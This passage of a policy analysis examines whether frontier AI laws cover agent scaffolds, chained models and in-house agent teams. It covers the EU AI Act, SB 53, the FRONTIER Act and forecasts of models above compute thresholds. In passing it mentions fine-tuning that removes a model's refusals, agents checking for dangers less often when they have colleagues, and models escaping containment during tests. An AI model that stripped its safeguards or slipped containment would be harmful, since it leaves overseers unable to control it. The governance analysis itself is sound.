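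An example with invented numbers shows why testing one agent would not reveal this. Suppose an agent working alone checks for a certain danger 90% of the time. If three agents each still checked 90% of the time, independently, at least one would check 99.9% of the time, so a tester would expect the team to be safer. But if each agent checks only 40% of the time when it has colleagues, at least one checks about 78% of the time, which is worse than a single agent. If one agent is made responsible and goes back to checking 90% of the time, the figure rises to about 96%. Testing an agent alone would measure the 90% correctly but miss the drop to 40%, which happens only when the agent has colleagues.

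OpenAI's clause on agentic systems could also fail to cover this kind of failure, because it applies to agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and a team may do the same work as a single agent, but less carefully. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage might cover such a team if an organisation relied on it heavily, but carelessness is not the same as undermining operators.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent serving everyone with a separate agent for each user, in four simulated settings where users shared resources. The group did worse when each user had their own agent.

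This can happen without any agent making a mistake. For example, four people might share a resource. Taking an extra unit gives the person who takes it a benefit of 3, but each of the four loses 1 because there is less left. An agent that works for one person sees a net gain of 2 and takes the unit. If all four agents do so, each person gains 3 but loses 4. One agent acting for all four would compare a benefit of 3 with a total loss of 4 and leave the unit alone.

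A test with a single user would give the separate agent a perfect score, since it did what was best for that user. The result depends on whom each agent works for, which is part of the deployment. This does not show that one agent should serve everyone, because somebody would have to decide how it weighs their interests. The settings were also simulated, and real users might complain or change their instructions when the resource ran low.

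Before release, a developer can test for some of these effects by giving copies of its model different roles and users, but such tests do not cover groups that include rival companies' agents.

### Better tests and their limits

Defenders of model-level rules can reply that developers should test better, and that none of these cases requires a regulator to find every builder. Goemans and colleagues want rules beyond the model, but they agree that model-level governance can partly adapt. They suggest improving elicitation, working with partners, monitoring after release, and forecasting.

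Better elicitation starts from an attacker with a stated budget and amount of time. This works well for inference gain, because a developer can afford the same long runs as an attacker, at about $10 each on AISI's security tasks. It works less well for scaffolds, because a few testers are competing with everyone who later uses the model. If 10,000 outside builders each had an independent one in 2,000 chance of finding a scaffold better than the testers' best, the chance that at least one would succeed is over 99%. A safety margin protects the developer as long as the better scaffold improves results only slightly, as was usually the case in the coding tests. The improvement may be larger for tasks where nobody has yet built a good scaffold.

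Through partnerships, testers can get expertise or restricted data from government institutes and national security agencies, and rival developers can examine each other's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did for alignment in 2025. But one agency's secret data on software flaws is a poor guide to what another state could do with its own, and testers cannot draw on a hostile state's specialists. Broader risks also require a wider range of partners. Goemans and colleagues think that understanding the effects of many agents operating at once might take economists, social scientists and the companies that run online platforms.

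The espionage case is the best evidence for monitoring after release. Anthropic noticed the group using Claude, closed the accounts and warned the targets. It could not have done this if the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines.

Monitoring can also find a dangerous system too late. One of OpenAI's conditions for tracking a danger under its framework is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Monitoring helps against such dangers only if it catches the preparation for an attack, so a developer that planned to rely on it would need evidence that preparation takes long enough to notice.

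Forecasting could give earlier warning. Goemans and colleagues think it is most promising for inference gain, which tends to follow regular curves. If a model solves 40% of tasks with 10 million tokens and each doubling adds 5 points, a forecaster can estimate 55% at 80 million without running the larger tests, though the curve may flatten. Scaffolds improve less steadily. For restricted assets and large numbers of interacting agents, researchers would struggle even to measure the present level, so they have no baseline to project from.

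Goemans and colleagues concluded in June that it was difficult to base important safety decisions on forecasts. Five months later, Anthropic based its finding about automated research partly on what it expected from future models. The policy allows this for good reason, since Anthropic, according to Zinner, admitted in its filing that it had failed in the past to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. But Anthropic did not name the future models or state how much acceleration it expected from them, and METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not share publicly because of Anthropic's redactions.

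## Whether assembled systems fall outside the laws as written

Companies can rewrite their own policies, as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have done. Statutes are harder to change and bind every firm they cover, so their wording matters more to anyone who thinks present rules miss assembled systems. Several frontier AI laws and bills mention tools, new features or combinations with other software, but almost all of them put the resulting duty on the company that trained the model, and only once a model has crossed a threshold.

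### Models and systems under the AI Act

The AI Act defines models and systems separately. In the text that AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) reproduces, an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many kinds of system. A system that uses such a model and can serve many purposes, such as ChatGPT, is a "general-purpose AI system". But the duties concerning "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable AI, apply only to models. A system acquires heavy duties mainly through its intended purpose, such as sorting job applications, regardless of its capability.

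Under the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 51* gives as amended to July 2026, a model can enter the systemic-risk class in two ways. It can have "high impact capabilities", which regulators presume if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

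Before designating a model, the Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act (Council of the EU, 2024). Most describe the model or its market, such as its number of parameters or business users. The fifth covers benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to". The European Commission has confirmed that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could therefore come under the heaviest duties because of what it can do with a terminal and a browser.

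This is the nearest the Act comes to making an assembled system the trigger. The Commission would still be designating a model, and the duties would fall on its provider, the firm that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. Annex XIII also leaves open whether tools the developer never offered count, such as a terminal that the start-up in the running example may give the model. The preamble favours a broad reading, since the European Commission's *Recital 111* accepts that people may understand a model's full abilities better after its release, or once other organisations start using it.

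Once a model is in the class, its provider can show that it manages risk properly by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Commission cites several of the Code's provisions on autonomy and agents. Under the appendix on elicitation, testers should match the skill of likely attackers and use scaffolds and tools like those they expect the model to have in use, including integrations they know about. As written, this is close to Google DeepMind's practice, and it has the same weakness, because a provider can match only the systems it knows about or expects.

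Providers must also document how the parts fit together. For a systemic-risk model, the technical file for regulators includes, where applicable, a description of how its software components feed into one another. Firms that build on a model are entitled to learn which tools it needs and how it interacts with outside software. The minimum list of what providers must tell those firms doesn't include evaluation results, which go into the technical file. The start-up might therefore never learn how many attempts the testers allowed, although Goemans and colleagues would want it to know.

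Safeguards in the surrounding system do not take a model out of the EU AI Act's class of models with systemic risk. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) advise it to include information on expected tool use in that argument. The guidelines reject the argument that filters or other protections have already removed the risk. The provider can count those protections towards its duty to reduce the risk, but they do not remove the duty.

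### The one-third rule

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but the Act does not specify when this makes a start-up the provider of a new model. Under the guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Its *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

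The model in the running example took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, so the start-up would cross the threshold if it used more than 10^25 operations for fine-tuning, which would cost about $7 million at the price Heim and Koessler assumed. If the developer keeps its figure secret and the start-up cannot estimate it, the threshold falls to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, so a developer's secrecy can subject its customers to a stricter rule. A start-up that crosses the threshold must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model.

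A scaffold uses no training compute, so the start-up's share of the original compute would be zero even if its coding agent doubled the model's success rate at breaking into networks. The one-third figure is only an indication, but a scaffold that significantly changes what the model can do probably still wouldn't meet the test, because the test concerns firms that modify a model. The guidelines explain that modifications typically involve further training, and the agent leaves the model unchanged.

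The rule also fits poorly with specialised fine-tuning that uses little compute. An attacker who retrains a model to remove its refusals needs far less than a third of the original compute, yet may change the danger more than a firm that uses 10^25 operations to teach the model Portuguese. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the threshold and calls the rule primarily forward-looking. It set the threshold as a share of the original compute so that firms modifying small models would not face a stricter rule than firms modifying large ones.

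### State laws and a federal bill

Of the American texts, California's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, had the broadest wording on systems. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, its final version defined "covered models" as those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or fine-tuned from such models with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The bill also had a category of derivatives, which included a copy of a covered model "combined with other software". The developer's duty of care extended to derivatives, so the developer would have had to consider a customer's coding agent built on its model. The customer would have had no such duty unless it did enough fine-tuning to become a developer.

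SB 53, which became law in 2025, deals with systems through its definition of catastrophic risk and has no category for derivatives. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises the definition as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's use of a frontier model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Harm counts only if the model materially contributed to it. This implies that harm done through a larger system counts when the model's contribution was material, but the summary gives no threshold for that.

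Amendments narrowed the bill. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, they merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of catastrophic risk and required safety frameworks only from large developers. The legislature acknowledged this gap in its findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

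Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that New York's RAISE Act, which used a similar compute threshold, originally covered distilled models and set a minimum compute cost of $100 million. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language. Without the distillation clause, a distilled model can stay outside the law. Illinois's SB 315 also matches California's definition, so the three state laws that John Bailey compares now share this gap. The European guidelines also exclude the compute used to train the teacher model from a distilled model's total.

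The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) has the most detailed wording on systems now before American legislators. The bill defines a "large" developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, over the previous 36 months, has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. Such a developer would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor to check its compliance. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would also need a licensed outside organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

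The bill defines deployment to include making a model available for "combination with other software". It also requires a developer to publish a new report when it significantly changes how it deploys a model, such as by adding a feature, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Giving an unchanged model a browser and a terminal might trigger this requirement. OpenAI has a similar rule that a new deployment can need a second assessment, but neither rule covers a start-up that adds the same tools to someone else's model.

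In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, one of the sponsors praised the bill for tying its coverage to substantial investment in AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan also proposed a spending trigger, but theirs would replace the compute threshold, while the bill's spending test narrows it. A firm that only builds agents on other companies' models would have no duties under either approach.

The bill would also let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, although it would require them to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances are mostly a reason to lower the thresholds, as the Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations suggest. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold.

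Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with four other members. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it covers one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed in September that the bill had only been referred to two House committees.

| Text | What starts the main duties | What the duties examine | Wording that touches systems |
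|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model above 10^25 operations, or one the Commission designates | The model throughout its life | Tools as a ground for designation |
| SB 53 | A model above 10^26, with revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Risks from the developer's frontier models, including internal use | Excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | A model above 10^26, as in California | Much the same as in California | New York dropped its clause on distilled models |
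| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A model above 10^26, plus revenue and spending tiers | Frontier models, with audits and internal use | New features; combination with other software |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A model above 10^26 costing over $100 million, or heavy fine-tuning of one | Covered models and their derivatives | Derivatives include combinations with other software |

### A security agent on a licensed model

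Suppose a ten-person firm licenses a model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train. Without changing the model's weights, the firm uses it to build a security agent that finds flaws in customers' software and exploits them to prove they are real.

In Europe, the model's developer has all the systemic-risk duties, while the firm is the provider of a system. The firm must not build a system for a prohibited purpose, such as harmful manipulation, and must meet the transparency rules if its agent talks to people. Otherwise it probably has no duties, because finding security flaws is not in itself one of the sensitive uses the Act lists. When drafting its proposal, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would be subject to no requirements. The firm can complain to the EU's AI Office if the developer breaks the rules.

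Under the guidelines, if a model's developer is outside the EU and has clearly excluded the European market, a firm that uses the model in a system it sells there becomes the model's provider. A ten-person firm would then have to evaluate and secure a frontier model whose weights it has never held. The Commission wants someone to be responsible for every general-purpose model used in Europe. The rule applies regardless of how capable the agent is, so it would also cover a language-learning app.

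Under SB 53 the firm has no duties as a frontier developer because it has trained nothing. The model's developer has those duties, and a large developer's framework must explain how it assesses catastrophic risks from its frontier models. Those risks include risks from what customers do with the model, so the law covers the agent indirectly, but the developer largely decides how closely to examine it. Under SB 1047 the agent would have been a derivative, and the model's developer would have had to take reasonable care over it.

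American law becomes less certain if the firm changes the weights even slightly. The FRONTIER Act counts the operations used in "the original training run" and in any later fine-tuning by a developer. On a literal reading, a model fine-tuned for an hour would have a total just over 1.5 × 10^26 operations. It is unclear whether the firm would then have "trained" a frontier model. If so, it would owe public reports on the model and prompt reports of serious incidents, but not a framework, because it is not large. The European one-third rule and SB 1047's fixed figure for fine-tuning both avoid this problem.

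### Five models in a chain

Another firm has trained five specialised models with 4 × 10^24 operations each and connected them with ordinary software. One plans the work, and the others search, write code, test it and check the results. Training all five took 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the European threshold.

The European count applies to each model separately. Each used well over 10^23 operations in training, the level at which the Commission generally treats a model that produces language as general-purpose. If the firm puts the models on the market, it must therefore meet the ordinary duties, such as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Regulators do not presume that any of the models poses systemic risk.

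The firm would exceed the threshold if it merged three of the five models instead of passing messages among all five. The guidelines require a developer that merges or averages several sets of weights to add up the compute that trained them, which for three models comes to 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If the firm put all five sets of weights into a single network, with a trained component that sends each question to one of them, the network might count as one model. The guidelines also mention integrating existing weights, but they give no example close to this.

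The firm could also use the five models to train a sixth. It would have to count the operations used to generate private training data, but not those used to train the first five, so the sixth could also stay below 10^25 operations.

It is easy to defend rules that don't add up the training compute of every model in the chain. The case for counting operations depends on what they achieve when a developer uses them to train a single model, and nobody has shown that five separate models gain as much from the same total. If the rules did add up compute, a company that used fifty small models for fifty languages would also cross the threshold without having built anything dangerous. The stronger complaint is that no frontier rule requires anyone to test the chain, whatever it can do.

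The Commission could respond by designating the planning model and treating the other four as tools it has access to. The wording of Annex XIII allows this reading, because the planner calls the others much as it would call a search engine. The Commission has not published an example of such a designation. If five different developers had made the models, the Commission would have to choose one developer, who might not know the chain existed.

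Neither Californian text covers the chain. The chain's training compute totals a fifth of 10^26 operations, and even 26 such models, which together exceed 10^26, would not make their owner a frontier developer. A May 2024 version of SB 1047 might eventually have covered each model individually. It included any model trained with enough compute to suggest that it would perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. If better algorithms double the value of training compute every nine months, a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations would meet that standard after about three and a half years. Later amendments removed the clause.

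### A laboratory's in-house team

In the third case, a frontier laboratory runs a team of agents only for its own staff. If the laboratory sells a version of the same model in Europe, the guidelines fairly clearly cover the internal version too, because they treat everything the developer does after the large pretraining run as part of one model's life. An internal version with more reinforcement learning therefore still counts as the model on sale, and the provider must keep assessing and reducing its systemic risk.

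An unreleased model from a new pretraining run is harder to classify. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. But the guidelines treat a model as put on the market if its developer uses it internally for processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Agents that review customers' accounts for misuse might meet this test. Agents that plan experiments for the next model probably would not, although METR's work suggests that they deserve the most attention.

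This question became an enforcement matter because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models reached real computers during security tests. The Next Web reported in October 2026, citing Euronews, that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

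Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts these tests beyond the Act. Article 2(6), one of two provisions that might support them, excludes AI developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads this as covering only AI built specifically for that purpose, not internal use in general. The preamble supports this reading. According to the AI Act Explorer's copy, any other AI system used for research remains subject to the Act. A model that its developer intends to sell is unlikely to qualify, even while researchers are testing it.

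The companies have a better argument under Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. AI Act Explorer's *Recital 25* expressly extends this exclusion to work on commercial products. It would help OpenAI, whose model was unreleased, more than it would help Anthropic with any Claude model already on sale when tested.

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data. Anthropic's testers meant to run a simulation, so the company could argue that it never conducted a real-world test. The Commission could answer that the conditions were real. The Act does not expressly address tests that were meant to be simulations but took place in real conditions.

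A large developer cannot avoid California's SB 53 by using a team of agents only internally, because the developer's framework must cover internal use, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* confirms.

The duty still covers only frontier models. A laboratory might come under the law because it once trained a model above 10^26 operations, then run its in-house team on newer models below that figure. The definition of catastrophic risk would not cover that team, however capable it was. Kaplan's disclosure makes this a practical concern. The law's reliance on a developer's largest model protects the public less than it might seem to.

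The FRONTIER Act has the same limit but would require more. Large developers would have to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. They would also have to report within 72 hours if they had good reason to believe they had lost control of a frontier model. The bill does not define loss of control, so it is unclear whether the term would cover a model breaking into an outside system during a badly configured test. SB 1047 would also have covered internal use, except use exclusively for training or reasonable evaluation.

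### What other law reaches

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply directly to whoever builds the system. They cover safety components of certain regulated products and a list of sensitive uses, including employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Providers must manage risks from foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to include interaction with other AI systems. A firm that built the five-model chain for a customer to screen job applicants would have to assess the whole chain, but it would usually have no such duty if the customer wanted the chain for finding security flaws, even though that use might be far more dangerous.

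These rules were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. The European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months, to December 2027 at the latest, in a package that has since amended the Act (Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Product liability applies after harm has occurred. The EU's revised directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so someone injured by a defective agent can claim against the firm that made it. The maker of a defective component, which may include the model's developer, can also be liable. This gives both firms a reason to test, however much compute was used to train the model. But an agent may not count as defective if it attacks a stranger because its user told it to.

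Criminal law applies to anyone who uses an assembled system to break into a network, and the Chinese court's conviction of AlienChat's developers shows that it can also reach a system's builders. But computer-crime offences generally require intent, which would be hard to prove against careless testers who believed their model was attacking a simulation. American states also have laws on automated decisions, and the Center for Data Innovation points out that these depend on how people use a system rather than how they build it. They deal with harms such as discrimination and would do little about a security agent.

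### Gaps, indirect duties and open questions

| Assembly | EU AI Act | SB 53 | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security agent on a licensed model above 10^26 | Frontier duties for the model's developer; ordinary system rules for the firm | Duties for the model's developer only | The developer would have answered for the agent as a derivative |
| Five chained models of 4 × 10^24 each | Ordinary model duties; frontier duties only if the Commission designates a model | None | None |
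| In-house team at a frontier laboratory | Duties if the model is on the market or internal use counts as such; research exemption in dispute | Framework must cover it, if its models are above 10^26 | Duties, except for training and evaluation |

The chain is the clearest case of a system outside the laws, because no single model or firm in it meets a trigger. Exclusions in the AI Act leave out more systems. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it leaves out many of the governments that hold the secret data and expertise that Goemans and colleagues worry about. Someone who uses an AI system for purely personal purposes has no duties as its user. A builder who publishes a scaffold under a free and open-source licence is also outside the Act, unless the system is high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency rules.

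The law applies to the security agent only through the model's developer, so the remedies are blunt. If the agent proved dangerous, the Commission could require the developer to reduce the risk or even recall the model, but a recall would affect every other customer who uses it. The developer could act more precisely by closing one account, but only if it runs the model on its own servers and notices the problem.

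Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the EU AI Act, which does not settle whether tools added by an outside firm can justify designating a model, when a trained combination of models becomes one model, or how the research exemptions apply to a test that escapes containment. The Commission's guidelines answer some related questions but do not bind the courts. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading, and the planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI could produce the first case on the exemptions.

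## How many parties each approach would cover

Officials can enforce a rule only if they can find the firms it covers and have enough skilled staff to check them. Defenders of model-level rules argue that such rules are easier to enforce because few companies can afford to train the most capable models. But the number of models above any fixed compute threshold keeps growing, and a regulator who supervises a handful today may have to supervise hundreds within a few years.

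### Two forecasts

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start from the total computing power the world will use for AI, which they project will grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. They assume that training released models takes 40% of it in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, while experiments and running models take the rest. They then divide the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training computing power went to models at least a tenth the size of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, and nearly all the rest went to models between a hundredth and a tenth its size.

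Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead starts by projecting the size of the largest training run from hardware spending, the price of computing and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models are distributed below that run as they have been historically, adjusted for how many now cluster near the top. It includes a median scenario, a conservative one in which investment stalls, and an aggressive one in which investors expect AI to automate much of the economy.

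| Forecast | Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning's starting point | April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | – | About 30 (scenarios: 10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 165 (90% interval: 103 to 306) | 81 (90% interval: 45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI | 2030 | – | 235 (scenarios: 61 to 528) |

The forecasts are roughly consistent. If Epoch AI's median grows by the same factor each year between its two forecast dates, it reaches about 120 at the start of 2029, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. Both forecasts used Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate data.

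That database leaves out many smaller models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 operations, but counted only 156 of them as notable. As a fixed threshold falls further behind the frontier, the forecasts will miss more of the models above it. Epoch AI also counts each large training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which was made by training V3 further, count as one model. A law that treated them separately would cover more models. On the other hand, the European rules don't apply to a model that its developer offers only in China.

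Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. Their median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. The number is stable because, in their method, it depends on how concentrated training compute is, not on the total. For example, if the largest run takes a fifth of all training compute, the total is five times the largest run, and the 90% that goes to models in the top band is 4.5 times the largest run. If those models average about 40% of the largest run, as the fitted pattern implies, there are about eleven of them, whether the largest run took 10^26 operations or 10^28.

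A moving threshold would keep a regulator's workload steady, but it would also release models from supervision when somebody else trained a bigger one, even though the older models would be as capable as before. The Center for Data Innovation favours a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risk, with regular updates by a federal body. It points out that the AI Act already defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, although the Act's presumption uses a fixed number.

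### What Anthropic's disclosure changes

Many of the figures in Epoch AI's database are outside estimates, and Anthropic now says that outsiders have typically overestimated its training compute. Kumar and Manning's median forecast puts 165 models above 10^25 operations, 81 of them above 10^26. If every estimate were three times too high, and models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 40 models would drop below each threshold. That would leave about 125 above 10^25, a quarter fewer, and about 40 above 10^26, half as many.

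Nobody has shown that the error is that large or that other companies share it. Kumar and Manning also fitted their pattern to models released before 2024, which the disclosure does not cover. The disclosure casts more doubt on their assumptions about later years, especially that 30 to 40% of compute goes to training released models. If a company can stay at the frontier by using more of its compute for experiments and less for each training run, fewer models will exceed any given threshold than they expected.

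The forecasts for 10^26 are therefore probably too high. Those for 10^25 are more reliable, because a model that outsiders estimate at 2 × 10^26 but that actually took 6 × 10^25 is still above 10^25. A lower count at 10^26 would make the regulator's job easier, but only because some very capable models would fall below the threshold.

Secrecy would do more damage to a moving threshold. If outsiders believed that the largest run had used 5 × 10^27 operations when it had used 5 × 10^26, they would set the threshold at 5 × 10^26 instead of 5 × 10^25 and cover almost nothing. A regulator would need the true figures from developers, in confidence if necessary.

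### From models to companies

Both forecasts contain assumptions that limit the number of companies, though neither gives a count. Kumar and Manning assume that the largest run takes between 5% and 50% of all training compute in a year. At most two developers could train at that scale if the share were 50%, while twenty could at 5% if each trained one such model. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, only one or two developers keep up the necessary investment.

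A spending test would probably cover a similar number of firms. The $1 billion trigger in the Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan would pay for about fourteen final training runs of 10^26 operations at the price Heim and Koessler assumed. A company could therefore train one such model, spend several times its cost on staff and experiments, and still fall below the trigger. The estimate of two to twenty firms is inferred from forecasts rather than counted from company accounts, but the true number would have to be ten times higher before the firms became hard to supervise.

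METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half staff about eleven weeks and answered only one question. At that rate, studying twenty companies once a year would take about twelve people. A full review of each company's security, testing and internal use would take several times as many. A government could still afford that many people if it could hire them.

### Anthropic's draft bill

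In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed rules for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Those developers would have to test their models, publish the results, protect their weights and training infrastructure, and engage at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of their work. Four hypothetical companies, whose only income is from AI, illustrate how this differs from the existing laws.

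| Company | Largest model | AI revenue | AI research spending | AI Act's systemic-risk duties | SB 53 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 2 × 10^25 | $20 million | $60 million | Yes | No | No |
| Software company | 3 × 10^25 | $700 million | $300 million | Yes | No | Yes |
| Research-heavy newcomer | 1.5 × 10^26 | $30 million | $400 million | Yes | Lighter duties only | No |
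| Large laboratory with efficient models | 8 × 10^25 | $3 billion | $2 billion | Yes | No | Yes |

The last row is the best argument for Anthropic's design, because the lower threshold would catch a large laboratory that California's law misses.

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk to it within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

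David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected the next day. He allowed that some of the ideas might suit "true frontier companies", but 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he objected again on 30 November, arguing that the line was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models, and that smaller firms and independent developers would find the costs harder to absorb than the big laboratories would.

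Sacks's complaint about small firms applies poorly to Anthropic's framework, which exempts the start-up in the table no matter what it trains. It applies better to the AI Act, whose presumption has no revenue test. His figure of 10^27 may be right for some companies, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some at the frontier, took less than a tenth of that, so for them the gap he describes is less than tenfold.

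The concern that the rules would eventually cover many companies is harder to dismiss. A run of 10^25 operations costs only about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's price, so many software companies could cross the compute line if they wanted their own model. The company test would then be nearly the only limit on the number covered, and AI revenue is growing fast. A firm that earns $60 million from AI and triples that figure every year passes $500 million in the second year. Congress could index the dollar figures or let officials raise them, but that would give companies something else to lobby about.

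*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a reply in which Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft and described it as a translation of the June framework into legislative language. A bill that kept both of the framework's conditions would spare most of the firms Sacks was worried about. But Cimino's remarks on state law, on blocking models and on how much harm a model must threaten responded to safety advocates, who thought the draft too weak. Anthropic's reply to Sacks has to be inferred from the framework and from its earlier endorsement of SB 53, which praised the law for exempting start-ups and smaller companies that were less likely to develop powerful models.

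The safety advocates' criticism also concerns evaluators. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Having few developers makes this worse, because if only twenty companies in the country have to buy evaluations, an evaluator that displeases two of them may lose a tenth of its market. A rule that covers few companies but relies on private evaluators therefore still needs someone to supervise the evaluators. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act's on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

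Coverage also depends on whether federal law overrides state law. The draft would have overridden state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If Congress adopted both that provision and the framework's company test, the research-heavy newcomer in the table would lose its duties in California and gain no federal ones, even though it trained the largest model of the four.

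Anthropic has since retreated on this. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive, Amodei (2026), set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the company, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. On 7 December, according to 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), he conceded that the company should not have presented the leaked text as what looked like a complete bill, and that its clause on state law was too broad. He now wants federal rules to serve mainly as a minimum, which would leave California free to keep the newcomer under its own law.

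### Firms that build on other companies' models

Neither forecast includes companies that build agents on somebody else's model. Kumar and Manning warned that their figures might be too low because a law could also cover firms that add scaffolding. The European Commission later issued guidelines whose one-third rule leaves out nearly all such firms.

The number of firms building AI systems matters less than the number whose systems can do much more than the underlying models, and nobody can identify those firms without testing their systems. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20,000 firms sell or use agents they have built on other companies' models, and that 1% of these firms have agents that advance what AI can do. The regulator would have to find 200 firms, at least ten times as many as a spending test would cover.

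Testing all 20,000 agents would not be very expensive. At the UK AI Security Institute's cost of about $10 for a long run, one pass through 100 security tasks would cost $1,000 per agent, or $20 million in total. Finding the firms and getting working copies of their agents would be harder, and the results would go out of date whenever a builder changed its scaffold or its model supplier released a new model. Studying the 200 exceptional firms as METR studied Anthropic would take about 120 people, ten times as many as for twenty developers. Many of the 200 might be too small to employ anyone who could run the tests or answer the regulator's questions.

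A legislature could keep the list of builders manageable by requiring them to report themselves, or by covering only firms that sell agents for hacking or other sensitive work. Self-reporting would miss dishonest firms, and covering only sellers would miss customers that build agents for their own use.

### The four approaches compared

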